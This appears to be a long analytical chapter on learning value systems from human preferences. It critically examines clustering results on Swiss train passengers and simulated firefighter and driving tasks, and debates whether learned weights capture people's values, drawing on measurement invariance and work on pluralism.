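In the follow-up, the algorithm can also merge clusters. If two sets of weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value, all members move to the larger cluster. For example, clusters with weights of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.67, 0.22, 0.11) would merge. Unlike conciseness, this rule compares the weights rather than the choices they lead to. In the example with four trains, it would keep apart two clusters with weights of 0.65 and 0.90 on speed, even though both weights give the same answer to every question that Ana, Ben and Carla faced.

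## What the method recovered from train passengers and simulated societies

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their approach on the Swiss rail passengers and on two simulated societies. Nobody knows the passengers' true priorities, so that test can only show how well the learned value systems reproduce their choices and whether the clusters make sense. In the simulations, the researchers set everyone's priorities.

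### How the passengers' choices were collected

The choices come from a survey, published in 2002, about the introduction of tilting trains in Switzerland. According to Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026) in *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets*, each of the 388 passengers first checked the details of a train trip they had reported. They then made nine choices between two hypothetical routes, whose times and prices were variations on that trip's. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway, which is the interval between trains. The survey produced 3,492 choices, split almost evenly between the two options.

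Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided these choices. A faster route is better for time efficiency, and a cheaper one is better for cost efficiency. A route is more comfortable if it has both a shorter headway and fewer changes. When a route was better on only one of these two features, the researchers left the comfort ranking open and let the algorithm fill it in. This happened in 28% of the comparisons, including one passenger's choice between a train every 15 minutes with two changes and an hourly train with none.

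### One value system or three

The method reproduced 80.7% of the choices with a single value system for everyone and 84.5% with three. The table shows the three clusters, averaged over ten runs with different random starting points.

| Cluster | Passengers | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices reproduced | On business trips | On shopping trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
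| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

The overall gain of 3.8 points amounts to one more correctly reproduced choice for every three passengers. Most of the gain probably came from the 126 people outside the comfort cluster, because the single value system, like that cluster's own, rested almost entirely on comfort. If the single system fitted the comfort cluster as well as the cluster's own system does, it reproduced only about 69% of the other passengers' choices. Their new value systems reproduce about 80%, or roughly one more choice in nine.

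Some of this gain would appear even if there were no groups. Suppose every passenger followed the comfort system but departed from it at random on 20% of choices, and another value system gave the opposite answer on four of a passenger's nine comparisons. About 2.7% of passengers would, by chance, depart from the comfort system on at least three of those four, and the algorithm would move them to the other cluster. With two alternative value systems, this would raise the share of reproduced choices by up to 1.3 points, about a third of the actual gain. Fitting the weights to the passengers who moved would add a little more. The 3.8-point gain is therefore weaker evidence of different priorities than it seems, though chance sorting in this example doesn't account for all of it.

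The evidence for exactly three groups is weaker still. The method always used as many clusters as it was allowed, and the researchers varied that limit from 2 to 12. Their own criterion, the ratio of conciseness to errors, was highest with two clusters. They chose three because two reproduced only 81.5% of the choices, hardly more than a single value system did. That is a sensible reason, but it means the researchers chose the number of groups by judgment rather than by the formula meant to balance fit against separation.

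The paper also gives two different figures for the conciseness of the three clusters. According to the text, 46.1% of the preferences expressed by one value system can't be represented by the others, but the table of results gives 0.429. The table's figure is probably right, because dividing it by an error rate of 0.155 gives the table's reported ratio of 2.770, allowing for rounding, while 0.461 would give about 2.97.

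### What the comfort score absorbed

The single value system put a weight of 0.99 on comfort and none on time or cost. Taken literally, these weights mean that passengers wouldn't pay a franc to arrive an hour earlier. But when Muñoz and colleagues fitted a standard choice model to the same data, they found that passengers were willing to pay, on average, 0.45 francs to cut a minute of travel time, 0.28 francs to cut a minute from the time between trains, and 8.67 francs to avoid a change of trains.

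The comfort score therefore probably measures more than comfort. The network that computes it also receives travel time and cost. When the definition of comfort doesn't settle which of two trains ranks higher, the algorithm can raise the comfort score of the one the passenger preferred, even if the passenger chose it for speed or price. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the single value system benefited from these cases. Coherence stayed at 1 for all three values, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The researchers probably didn't count these unsettled cases as ties, because a neural network almost never predicts an exact tie and coherence would almost certainly have fallen below 1.

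The open cases can't explain everything, however. If comfort alone ranks the trains, the single value system must choose the more comfortable train in the 72% of comparisons where the definition applies. Let *a* be the share of choices it reproduces in the open comparisons and *b* the share in the others. Then

$$0.28\,a+0.72\,b=0.807$$

Even if *a* were 1, *b* would have to be at least 0.73. So passengers chose the train with better connections at least 73% of the time when one was clearly better. The prices estimated by Muñoz and colleagues also suggest that connections matter a great deal. By their figures, a train that runs every half hour and has one fewer change is worth about 17 francs more than an hourly one, and the average trip in the survey cost about 20 francs.

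Comfort therefore seems to have mattered to many passengers, but its weight also includes an unknown amount of concern for time and money. Limiting the comfort network's inputs to headway and changes would prevent it from tracking time or price directly. If the weight on comfort then fell sharply, the weights in the table would need a different interpretation.

### Trip purpose and trip length

To check whether the value systems were plausible, the researchers compared the clusters with passengers' income, access to a car and reasons for travelling, which the algorithm hadn't used. Business travellers were 2.4 times as common in the time cluster as in the whole sample, and shoppers were almost twice as common in the cost cluster. Passengers in the time cluster had above-average household incomes and were more likely to have a car available, while the reverse was true in the cost cluster.

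Converting the percentages into numbers of people shows how much evidence there is for each link. About 20 of the survey's 37 business travellers were in the time cluster, where chance would put about eight, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be an accident. But the cost cluster contained only about six shoppers where three were expected, and three extra people could well be chance. The researchers say that the pattern was consistent across all ten runs, but every run used the same passengers, so the consistency shows that the algorithm is stable and doesn't add to the sample.

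The link with business travel has at least two possible explanations. People who value their time highly may take more business trips, or almost anyone may choose the faster train when travelling for work, perhaps because an employer pays the fare. Each passenger's nine choices were all between variations of the same trip, so we can't use the survey to tell these explanations apart. Someone who would pay for speed on a business trip but save money on a shopping trip appears in the data with only one of those priorities.

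Trip purpose strongly affects how passengers trade time against money. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) cites estimates from the original survey report, in which an hour saved was worth 11.9 francs on leisure trips and 52.4 francs on business trips. But purpose only partly explains which cluster passengers were in. Around 45% of business travellers were outside the time cluster, and more than three quarters of the people in it were travelling for other reasons. Researchers could test the role of purpose directly by fitting one value system for each trip purpose and comparing the fit with that of the learned clusters. If the value systems for the four purposes predicted new choices as well as the clusters did, there would be little reason to attribute the clusters to lasting differences between people.

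Trip length may also have affected the clusters, because the survey offered long-distance and short-distance passengers very different trade-offs. Muñoz and colleagues list two leisure travellers among their unusual cases. One could save 44 minutes by paying 62 francs more. The other could save one minute by paying one franc more, but the two routes also differed by 45 minutes in headway and by two changes. Researchers can learn a good deal from the second passenger's answer about how that passenger weighs connections, but almost nothing about how they value time.

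The neural networks may have made this worse. The researchers scaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 across the whole dataset, which includes trips of over four hours, so a one-minute difference changes the input by less than half a percent of its range. Someone who makes short trips could end up in the comfort cluster mainly because none of their survey options saved much time or money. Comparing trip lengths between the clusters would show how serious the problem is.

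### How much of the fit would carry over to new choices

The researchers also ran several simpler or altered versions of the method. The table compares them with the main results.

| Method | Value systems | Choices reproduced | Coherence (time, cost, comfort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model without named values | 1 | 96.4% | About 0.5 or lower for each |
| Meanings first, then weights | 1 | 75.0% | 1, 1, 1 |
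| Meanings and weights together | 1 | 80.7% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Meanings and weights together | 3 | 84.5% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Together, with little pressure on meanings | 1 | 89.5% | 0.64, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Together, with little pressure on meanings | 3 | 86.4% | 0.92, 0.79, 0.90 |

The paper describes no held-out choices for the Swiss data, so these percentages show how well each model fits choices it was trained on. That matters most for the reward model without named values. It fits 3,492 answers using the same networks as the main method, which have about 2,700 adjustable parameters in total. No two passengers compared the same pair of routes, so their answers never directly contradict each other. A flexible enough model could therefore fit nearly all the answers with a single ranking, even if the passengers had completely different priorities.

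Other researchers' tests on the same data suggest that much of the 96.4% is overfitting, meaning that the model has learned patterns in the training data that don't hold for new data. In *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice*, a model that combines a simple weighted sum with neural networks predicted 77% to 82% of held-out choices, depending on its settings, compared with 75.5% for the best earlier result. An ordinary fully connected network predicted only 50% to 60%, little or no better than guessing. These models differ from those of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues and also use personal information such as income, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a model designed for this kind of data predicted at most about 82% of new choices, so 96.4% accuracy on the training data is weak evidence that a richer account of passengers' reasons would predict much better.

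This changes how to read the gap between 96.4% and 84.5%, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute to passengers' complicated reasons. Part of the gap may be real, but it could be far smaller or reversed on new choices. The 84.5% would probably fall on new choices as well, since the method used each passenger's nine choices both to assign the passenger to a cluster and to calculate the score. Assigning passengers to clusters from six of their choices and predicting the other three would give a fairer figure.

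Lack of training doesn't explain why learning in two stages scored only 75.0%, because each stage had 20,000 steps, compared with 5,000 for learning everything together. A comfort network trained on its own has nothing to guide it in the open 28% of comparisons, whereas one trained together with the weights can use passengers' overall choices to fill in the missing rankings. If the whole advantage of 5.7 points came from those comparisons, accuracy there would have risen by about 20 points. The experiment therefore supports learning comfort and the weights together, but it doesn't show whether the resulting account of comfort is better or only more convenient.

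The last two rows of the table show that, with little pressure to respect the meanings, three value systems reproduced fewer choices than one. Three identical systems would reproduce as many choices as one, so the search must have missed better solutions. Unequal training is a likely reason, since each candidate solution with several clusters received at most about 1,000 steps.

The clusters in that run also differed, with 166, 149 and 73 members. None put more than 0.12 of its weight on time, so the group that seemed to fit business travellers had disappeared. The way the method groups people therefore depends partly on how strictly it enforces the definitions of the values. The run doesn't refute the original clusters, because it also changed what the values meant.

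### From single choices to sequences of actions

A passenger chooses once between two complete routes, but a robot or a driver takes many actions in a row, and each action changes what is possible next. In their 2026 extension, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have annotators compare trajectories, as P3L does. The method, called SVSL-P, learns a separate reward for each value. In situation *s*, action *a* receives a reward $R_k(s,a)$ for value *k*, and the score of a trajectory τ on that value is the sum

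$$g_k(\tau)=\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}R_k(s,a)$$

A cluster's value weights combine these scores as before. The method must also produce a policy for each cluster, a rule for choosing the next action in every situation. That makes errors in the rewards more dangerous. A reward function may rank all the recorded trajectories correctly and still give high scores to strange behaviour that nobody recorded. Training a policy to maximise reward will tend to produce that behaviour.

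SVSL-P deals with this by showing annotators what its current policies do:

1. It learns initial rewards, weights and clusters from a fixed set of comparisons, using a version of the 2025 algorithm. It stops when coherence for each value and representativeness reach 85%.
2. It picks the weights of one of its value systems and acts in the simulated world with the current policy for those weights, adding some random actions. It stores what happens.
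3. At regular intervals, it shows pairs of stored trajectories to a random selection of annotators. They say which is better on each value and which they prefer overall.
4. It reassigns the annotators to the clusters that fit their answers best, then updates the rewards and weights. It also recalculates the rewards of the stored actions.
5. It improves the policies using the new rewards and returns to step 2.

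SVSL-P trains a single neural network for all the policies. The network takes the value weights as an input and estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Entering a cluster's weights gives that cluster's policy, so what the network learns about the world while training for one cluster can help with the others.

### The firefighter and car simulations

In one simulation, firefighters have to rescue people from a burning building and put out the fire. They have five possible actions and two values, professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives at all costs. When the fire has an intensity of 3 and the firefighter knows little about the building, gathering information earns 1 point for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity, while evacuating someone earns 0.4 for professionalism and 1 for proximity. Counting only these immediate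 rewards, a firefighter gathers information first if professionalism carries more than about 71% of the weight.

In the other simulation, a car drives through a grid of roads. The values are achievement (reaching the destination), safety for pedestrians, and comfort (avoiding bumps).

The researchers used the true rewards to compute good policies for many sets of weights. They kept sets whose policies lie on the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one value without doing worse on another. They simulated 15 firefighters, three for each of five sets of weights, and 28 annotators for the car, two for each of 14 sets. Each annotator made 200 overall comparisons and 200 on each value, and the researchers reserved half of these for testing.

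The main method used for comparison was PbMORL, which Mu, Luan and Jia published in 2024. Like SVSL-P, it learns a reward for each value and policies for different weights, but it doesn't identify groups. To compare the two, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues spread candidate weights evenly over the possible range, assigned each annotator to the best-fitting candidate and discarded the unused ones. They also tested SVSL, the version of the 2025 algorithm from step 1, which involves no new questions. The table gives averages over ten runs, measured on the reserved comparisons.

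| | Firefighters: SVSL | Firefighters: PbMORL | Firefighters: SVSL-P | Car: SVSL | Car: PbMORL | Car: SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Coherence, average of all values | 0.859 | 0.892 | 0.959 | 0.695 | 0.761 | 0.839 |
| Conciseness | 0.163 | 0.067 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| Clusters found | 2 | 2–4 | 4–5 | 1–5 | 5–9 | 4–6 |

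SVSL-P had the highest representativeness and coherence in both simulations. For the firefighters, it made less than half as many errors as PbMORL in reproducing overall preferences. For the car, the gain was smaller, with an error rate of 9.2% against PbMORL's 11.0%. Part of that gain may come from how the researchers adapted PbMORL. With three values, its 28 evenly spaced candidates differ by steps of about one sixth, which is too coarse to match many annotators closely. For the firefighters, the steps were only about 0.07, so SVSL-P's advantage there more likely comes from better rewards.

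Coherence for the car's comfort value was only 0.748, even with SVSL-P. The simulated annotators all shared the same true reward for comfort, as real annotators might not, so a perfect score was possible. The method misjudged a quarter of the comparisons about comfort and still reproduced 91% of overall preferences. High representativeness therefore doesn't guarantee that the weight on each named value refers to what people mean by it.

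The number of clusters also did not reliably indicate the number of groups. For the car, SVSL-P usually found four to six clusters among annotators with 14 different sets of weights. The researchers suspect that different weights often lead to nearly the same preferences in these small worlds, and the low conciseness supports this. Even for the firefighters, SVSL reproduced 91.5% of preferences with only two value systems. Unlike in the Swiss study, SVSL-P stayed well below the limit on clusters, which was 10 for the firefighters and 15 for the car.

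### How good the policies were

The researchers also measured how much each method's policies could cost an annotator. Let $V(\pi)$ list the total reward that a policy π earns on each value. For value weights *w*, the best policy in a reference set *F* earns the highest weighted total. The maximum utility loss is the largest shortfall that the learned policies *P* have for any weights:

$$\max_w\left[\max_{\pi\in F}w\cdot V(\pi)-\max_{\pi\in P}w\cdot V(\pi)\right]$$

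For the firefighters, *F* is the true Pareto front. The car's true front is unknown, so the researchers used policies trained on the true rewards instead. A loss of zero means the learned policies are as good as the reference policies for any set of weights. The researchers also calculated the hypervolume, which measures the range of outcomes that the policies match or beat, starting from a fixed poor result. The figures below cover only the policies of the final clusters.

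| | Firefighters: loss | Firefighters: hypervolume | Car: loss | Car: hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true rewards | 0 | 40.5 | 0 | 1.23 |
| SVSL | 46.7 | 0 | 18.6 | 0.48 |
| PbMORL | 1.24 | 31.4 | 1.78 | 1.19 |
| SVSL-P | 0.17 | 38.8 | 1.52 | 1.18 |

The results for SVSL show why the new questions matter. Its rewards reproduced 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences on comparisons it hadn't seen, yet its policies were useless. On the Pareto front, a policy earns roughly 4 to 7.5 points on each value, typically in about ten steps. The SVSL firefighter lost nearly 47 points, so it probably spent most of the 50 available steps on actions that achieved nothing and carried a one-point penalty each. The unseen comparisons came from the same trajectories as the training data, so they couldn't show what reward such behaviour would receive. P3L had a similar problem in the simulated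 kitchen.

SVSL-P produced clearly better policies than PbMORL for the firefighters and about equally good ones for the car. For the car, PbMORL covered a slightly wider range of outcomes, while SVSL-P's maximum loss was 0.26 points lower. That difference isn't convincing with ten runs, because the loss varied by more than 0.6 points from run to run for both methods.

Only 47.1% of the firefighter policies that SVSL-P learned for its clusters were exactly on the true Pareto front, against 40.8% for PbMORL, but the maximum loss was small, at 0.17 points. SVSL-P sometimes learned two value systems with different preferences that led to the same policy. Groups with these value systems would disagree when comparing trajectories but would want a firefighter to do the same thing.

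### What simulated annotators can't show

The simulated annotators fit the method's assumptions exactly. They all mean the same thing by each value, they care about nothing outside the list, and fixed weights determine their overall preferences. Real people may break any of these assumptions. The simulations can show that the algorithm works when the assumptions hold, but not how often they hold or how badly the results suffer when they don't. The test comparisons also came from annotators who were in the training data, so the experiments don't show how well the clusters would describe new people.

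Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose the true weights, so they could have checked directly whether the method recovered the groups. But they don't report how often annotators with the same true weights ended up in the same cluster, or give an overall measure of how close the learned weights were to the true ones. The weights would be hard to compare because the learned rewards can have different units, but the cluster assignments don't have this problem. High representativeness is only indirect evidence that the method recovered the groups, particularly in worlds where people with different priorities mostly agree.

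The simulated annotators also answered far more questions than people could. With the reported settings for the firefighters, SVSL-P has 11 of the 15 annotators each judge about 300 pairs of trajectories, and repeats this 400 times. Each annotator therefore judges 88,000 pairs on average. Each pair requires two answers about single values and one overall preference, which makes 264,000 answers per annotator. At ten seconds per answer, a real person would need more than 700 hours. For the car, each annotator gives about 107,000 answers. The researchers point out that SVSL-P's questions are easier than PbMORL's, because people judge only by their own priorities and not by weights that someone else has chosen. They agree, however, that the method would have to use far fewer questions to be practical with real people.

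## Do the recovered weights represent people's values?

Unlike the simulated annotators, real people have no preset value weights, but an algorithm will fit weights to their answers anyway. Interpreting these weights as a group's values requires assuming that all groups mean the same thing by each value, that people trade values off at fixed rates, that their priorities stay the same across situations, and that their choices express values at all.

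### Different weights or different meanings

A company can divide bonuses equally or by performance. One group of employees prefers the equal plan, and another prefers the performance plan. If each plan has a score from 0 to 1 for fairness and another for productivity, the second group's choice has at least two possible explanations.

| | Weights (fairness, productivity) | Scores of equal bonuses | Scores of performance bonuses | Totals |
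|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.7, 0.3 | 1.0, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.79 and 0.41 |
| Second group, if its weights differ | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.44 and 0.76 |
| Second group, if its idea of fairness differs | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.44 and 0.76 |

Under the first explanation, the second group cares little about fairness. Under the other, it cares about fairness as much as the first group but thinks it fairer to reward people for what they contribute. Both explanations give the same totals, so no number of choices between these two plans could show which explanation is right.

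Asking people which plan is fairer would settle this case, and the method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues does use such judgments. If the groups contradicted each other, coherence would fall. But these judgments show only which plan is fairer, not by how much. Suppose the groups always agree about that, but the second group sees only a quarter of the difference in fairness that the first group sees. If it weights fairness and productivity equally, its total for a plan is

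$$0.5\cdot\frac{g_F}{4}+0.5\,g_P=0.625\,(0.2\,g_F+0.8\,g_P)$$

where $g_F$ and $g_P$ are the first group's scores for fairness and productivity. The second group therefore ranks every possible plan as if it shared the first group's scores and gave fairness a weight of only 0.2. Coherence is perfect, and yet the weights understate how much this group cares about fairness. The earlier conclusion that one cluster cares six times as much as another about a value, relative to a second value, holds only if both clusters measure the values in the same units.

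Survey researchers face a similar problem when they compare values between countries. They call a questionnaire measurement invariant if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. The usual model, which *Education and Attitudes Toward Migration in a Cross Country Perspective* sets out, describes person *j*'s answer to question *i* in group *g* as

$$y_{ijg}=\tau_{ig}+\lambda_{ig}\,\eta_{jg}+\varepsilon_{ijg}$$

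Here $\eta_{jg}$ is how much the person cares about the value, and the loading $\lambda_{ig}$ is how strongly the answer depends on it. The intercept $\tau_{ig}$ is the expected answer when $\eta_{jg}$ is zero, and $\varepsilon_{ijg}$ is random error.

Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, distinguish three levels of invariance. Configural invariance requires the same questions to go with the same values in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Comparing the groups' averages requires scalar invariance. For example, one question asks respondents how similar they are to a person who thinks it is important to obey all the laws. If a translation makes the description sound milder in one country, people there may answer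 half a point higher than equally conformist people elsewhere, so the countries' averages would differ even if their values were the same.

Cieciuch and colleagues tested a questionnaire about 19 values on 3,011 people in eight countries. An earlier analysis of the same data, which required exactly equal loadings and intercepts, had found scalar invariance, the condition for comparing countries' averages, for only ten of the values. The new test allowed small differences between countries that average out to zero, and all 19 values passed. Whether the averages are comparable therefore depends partly on how strict the test is, and Cieciuch and colleagues say that researchers need more simulations to decide how much difference to allow. A 21-question version in the European Social Survey did worse, separating only seven values and failing to reach scalar invariance. *Understanding and assessing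 personality across cultures*, a review, advises against comparing cultures' average scores on the leading questionnaire about moral values.

Researchers disagree about what a failed test means. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that many failures occur because answer scales have fixed end points. If nearly everyone in a country gives the top answer, their answers vary little, and the statistical links between questions weaken even if everyone understands the questions in the same way. They prefer to check whether a measure relates to other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that statistical models for ordered answers can deal with the end points, and that the proposed check presupposes a comparable measure. *Evidence of validity does not rule out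 systematic bias* takes a middle position, arguing that narrow use of invariance tests can mislead but that biased data can also show the expected relations.

Welzel's objection is a good reason not to treat a failed test as proof that people mean different things. But value system learning requires people to mean the same thing, and the objection provides no evidence that they do.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defend the assumption by appealing to socialisation, the process through which people absorb the values of the society they grow up in. They concede that it may fail in multicultural societies, and they suggest learning each person's own meanings in future work. But they also expect clusters because they think culture shapes people's priorities. If culture can change how much people care about fairness, it can presumably also change what they think fairness is.

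*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a related problem, in which annotators interpret a criterion such as "harmless" differently. The remedy is a better questionnaire rather than a separate model for each group. Consistency checks can't reveal the problem, because an annotator can apply an unusual interpretation consistently.

Giving each group its own grounding would allow for different meanings, but the groups' weights would then no longer be comparable, as the calculation with a quarter of the difference shows. A partial solution comes from survey research, where some researchers accept comparisons between groups if at least two questions per value work the same way in every group. Researchers who study value systems could look for a few pairs of options whose difference in fairness all groups judge to be equally large, and use these to set a common scale. Finding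 such pairs would require asking people how large the differences are, or interviewing them about their reasons.

### Trade-offs that weights can't express

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the common assumption that a single score can represent everything a person wants. Such a score makes all options comparable. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom, and may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. They call this a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way.

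Making one option slightly better settles the choice if the two options were exactly tied, but not if there is a gap. For example, a slightly higher salary in the richer country probably wouldn't settle whether to emigrate. Forcing respondents to choose hides the gap, and coding "no preference" as 0.5 records it as a tie.

Researchers can represent gaps by replacing exact weights with ranges, similar to the interval-valued utilities that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention. In the earlier example, train P is better than train Q if speed has more than half of the weight. If a passenger's weight on speed is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, some weights in that range favour P and others favour Q, so the model gives no preference. If P becomes a little cheaper, which raises its low-cost score from 0.2 to 0.25, it beats Q when the weight on speed is above 0.48. The range still includes weights on both sides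 of 0.48, so the gap remains, as it should. A train that is worse than P on both values would still lose to P at every weight.

Absolute prohibitions are also hard to express with weights. Suppose a hospital must never share patients' records without consent, and a method gives privacy a weight of 0.95. A breach that loses one unit of privacy is then acceptable if it gains more than 19 units of something else. A higher weight raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. A model could instead rank options by privacy first and use other values only to break ties, or it could rule out all breaches before adding up the weighted values.

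The 2026 article by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues on sequences of actions takes a consequentialist view, which judges actions by their outcomes. This doesn't fit the moral views of some people, who think a promise binds even when breaking it would lead to a better result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a reward for the current situation can't favor keeping a promise unless the description of that situation records the promise.

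A reader of *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a forum post by McCay about values that resist comparison, objects that every action makes some trade-off between them. It does, but that doesn't show that the person has a stable rate of exchange. Someone who emigrates after months of doubt might reasonably have stayed. A method that infers a precise weight from that choice adds precision that the person's view doesn't have.

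Weights are easier to defend as a readable approximation in a limited domain. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that making values computable simplifies them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a single score can be appropriate in narrow contexts. They give travel planning as one example, because people are usually willing to weigh time against comfort. They object to using a single score for decisions that raise sharp moral or practical dilemmas.

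Researchers could test how good the approximation is by comparing a weighted sum of the learned scores on each value with a flexible function of the same scores that can represent thresholds. If the flexible function predicts new choices much better, the weights omit something important about how people combine values. This test would keep the meanings of the values fixed, unlike a comparison with a reward model that has no named values.

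### Priorities that depend on the situation

Passengers with the same priorities might all choose the faster of two trains 90% of the time on business trips and 10% of the time on leisure trips. A survey's results would then depend on which kind of trip it asked about.

If half of the passengers answer only about business trips and the other half only about leisure trips, the data show two groups with opposite preferences. Repeating the question gives a persistent disagreement of 0.64, although the passengers don't differ. If each answer is instead about a randomly chosen trip and nobody records which kind, passengers contradict themselves half the time. Persistent disagreement is then 0, and passengers seem to answer at random, although they have firm priorities on every trip.

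Recording the type of trip solves the problem if each passenger answers about both types. A passenger gives different answers 18% of the time when asked twice about the same type, and 82% of the time when asked once about each type. The Swiss survey can't provide this comparison because it covers only one trip per person.

Letting the weights depend on the context *c* is mathematically easy:

$$r_u(x,c)=\sum_k w_{uk}(c)\,g_k(x)$$

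Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest something similar, with a separate model for each value and weights that depend on the situation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list value systems that adapt to context as future work. But if a passenger could have any of three value systems for each of four trip purposes, there would be 3⁴ = 81 possible patterns. Researchers would need either many answers from each person or an assumption that most patterns don't occur.

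The list of values may also have to change with the context. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, point out that privacy matters on social media while physical health probably doesn't, and that privacy itself can mean being left alone or controlling one's data. They had small groups of annotators read citizens' opinions and list the values relevant to two topics, COVID-19 measures and sustainable energy. In tests with two policy experts and 72 crowd workers, these lists were more specific to their topics, and more suitable for labelling opinions, than a standard list of general values. The researchers expect people to find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between self-direction and security. However, weights on such specific values can't be carried over from one topic to another.

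Priorities can also change over time. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory underlies the questionnaire with 19 values, defines values as broad goals that apply across situations, which suggests that they should be fairly stable. A parent who starts to pay for faster trains after having a child may have cared about family all along, so the weight on speed can change while the underlying value stays the same. Weights for a narrow domain therefore probably change more often than people's general values.

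Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe other changes that are harder to interpret. People learn, reflect and deliberately take up new ways of life, but they also adapt to what is available. Passengers in a badly served region may stop caring about comfort because they no longer expect any. A low weight on comfort would describe their choices correctly, but a railway company would be wrong to conclude that they don't deserve better trains.

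Surveying the same people again after a year would show whether their weights had changed, and asking about their circumstances would help to explain why. The questions would also have to keep the same meaning. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, note that studies testing for this across countries and years often failed to establish it. Wu and Bodhwani recommend interpreting any alignment score as applying to a specified population under specified conditions. The Swiss weights, for instance, describe only the passengers and hypothetical trips in that survey.

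### What preferences reveal about values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and other reasons, so predicting how they would judge an unfamiliar kind of option requires knowing those reasons. The question annotators answer also matters. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, but that wouldn't settle whether they approve of such a model once they consider the legal and moral issues.

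Choices also contain mistakes. Random slips tend to average out, but a systematic mistake can look just like a value. If most passengers overestimate how often they will miss a connection, a method will overestimate how much they care about avoiding connections. A larger sample of the same kind of choices wouldn't correct this. Researchers would have to ask passengers what they expect, or give them accurate information and see whether they choose differently.

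Alignment research often ignores the distinction between preferences and values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and recorded how each treats values. They started from four influential papers on learning from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept those in which values were a central concern. The table shows some of the results and how often two readers of the same paper gave the same answer to the question behind each result.

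| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Uses preferences in place of values | 82% | 86% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Doesn't say whose values it means | 91% | 80% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

The finding about preferences seems fairly solid, but the one about static values is weak because two readers agreed only about half the time. The paper reports overall agreement of around 85%, but the 15 questions in its table average 70%. The readers resolved some disagreements by discussion, which may explain part of the difference. Two figures on annotators also conflict. The paper reports that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of annotators, and that 77% of the papers that used human annotators did not. For both to be true, about 126 papers would have had to use human annotators.

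Smart and colleagues chose papers that cite the standard work on learning from human feedback. Such papers are likely to use preferences, so the 82% describes that tradition rather than all research on values and AI. The figure does cover several methods described earlier, including variational preference learning.

Methods with explicit value weights avoid part of this criticism, because the values are named and researchers can report whose answers they used. But these methods share other features that Smart and colleagues criticise, such as assuming that people maximise a total score and relying on simple choices with little information about people's lives. Smart and colleagues recommend drawing on anthropology, which studies what people value in the setting where they act on it.

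The most reasonable reply is that preferences can be evidence of values without being the same thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this role for them. Researchers can check this evidence against independent sources. For example, they could show passengers descriptions of their own cluster's value system and another cluster's, and ask which fits them better. If only about half picked their own, the weights might still predict choices, but there would be little reason to think they express what passengers care about. People can misjudge themselves, so picking the other cluster's description wouldn't prove that the weights are wrong, but it would show researchers where to ask further questions.

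### What a group values and what is right

Even a perfect description of a group's values doesn't show whether the group is right. In discussions of this question, people often use "pluralism" to mean different things. Descriptive pluralism is the factual claim that people or groups hold different values. Value pluralism is the philosophical claim that several things, such as liberty and knowledge, are good in themselves and don't reduce to a single good. Relativism is the claim that whether a moral judgment is right depends on the standards of a society or group.

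Smart and colleagues mix these ideas when they define pluralism. They introduce it as the view that there are many goods, then add that it "recognizes that values are culturally relative and fundamentally vary across societies". None of the three claims implies the others. A utilitarian can accept that societies disagree, hold that only happiness is good in itself, and conclude that some societies are mistaken. A value pluralist can think liberty and equality matter everywhere, including where people ignore one of them. A relativist can believe that each society has just one supreme value.

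Learned value systems can support only descriptive pluralism. The methods don't test value pluralism, because researchers decide in advance that the list will contain several values. The learned systems can't support relativism either, because a record of what people prefer doesn't show what makes a judgment right. For example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that if most annotators don't notice certain forms of discrimination, a system that learns from their judgments will probably cause harm, however accurately it reproduces them. The same is true of a separate value system learned for a group that gives no weight to outsiders' interests.

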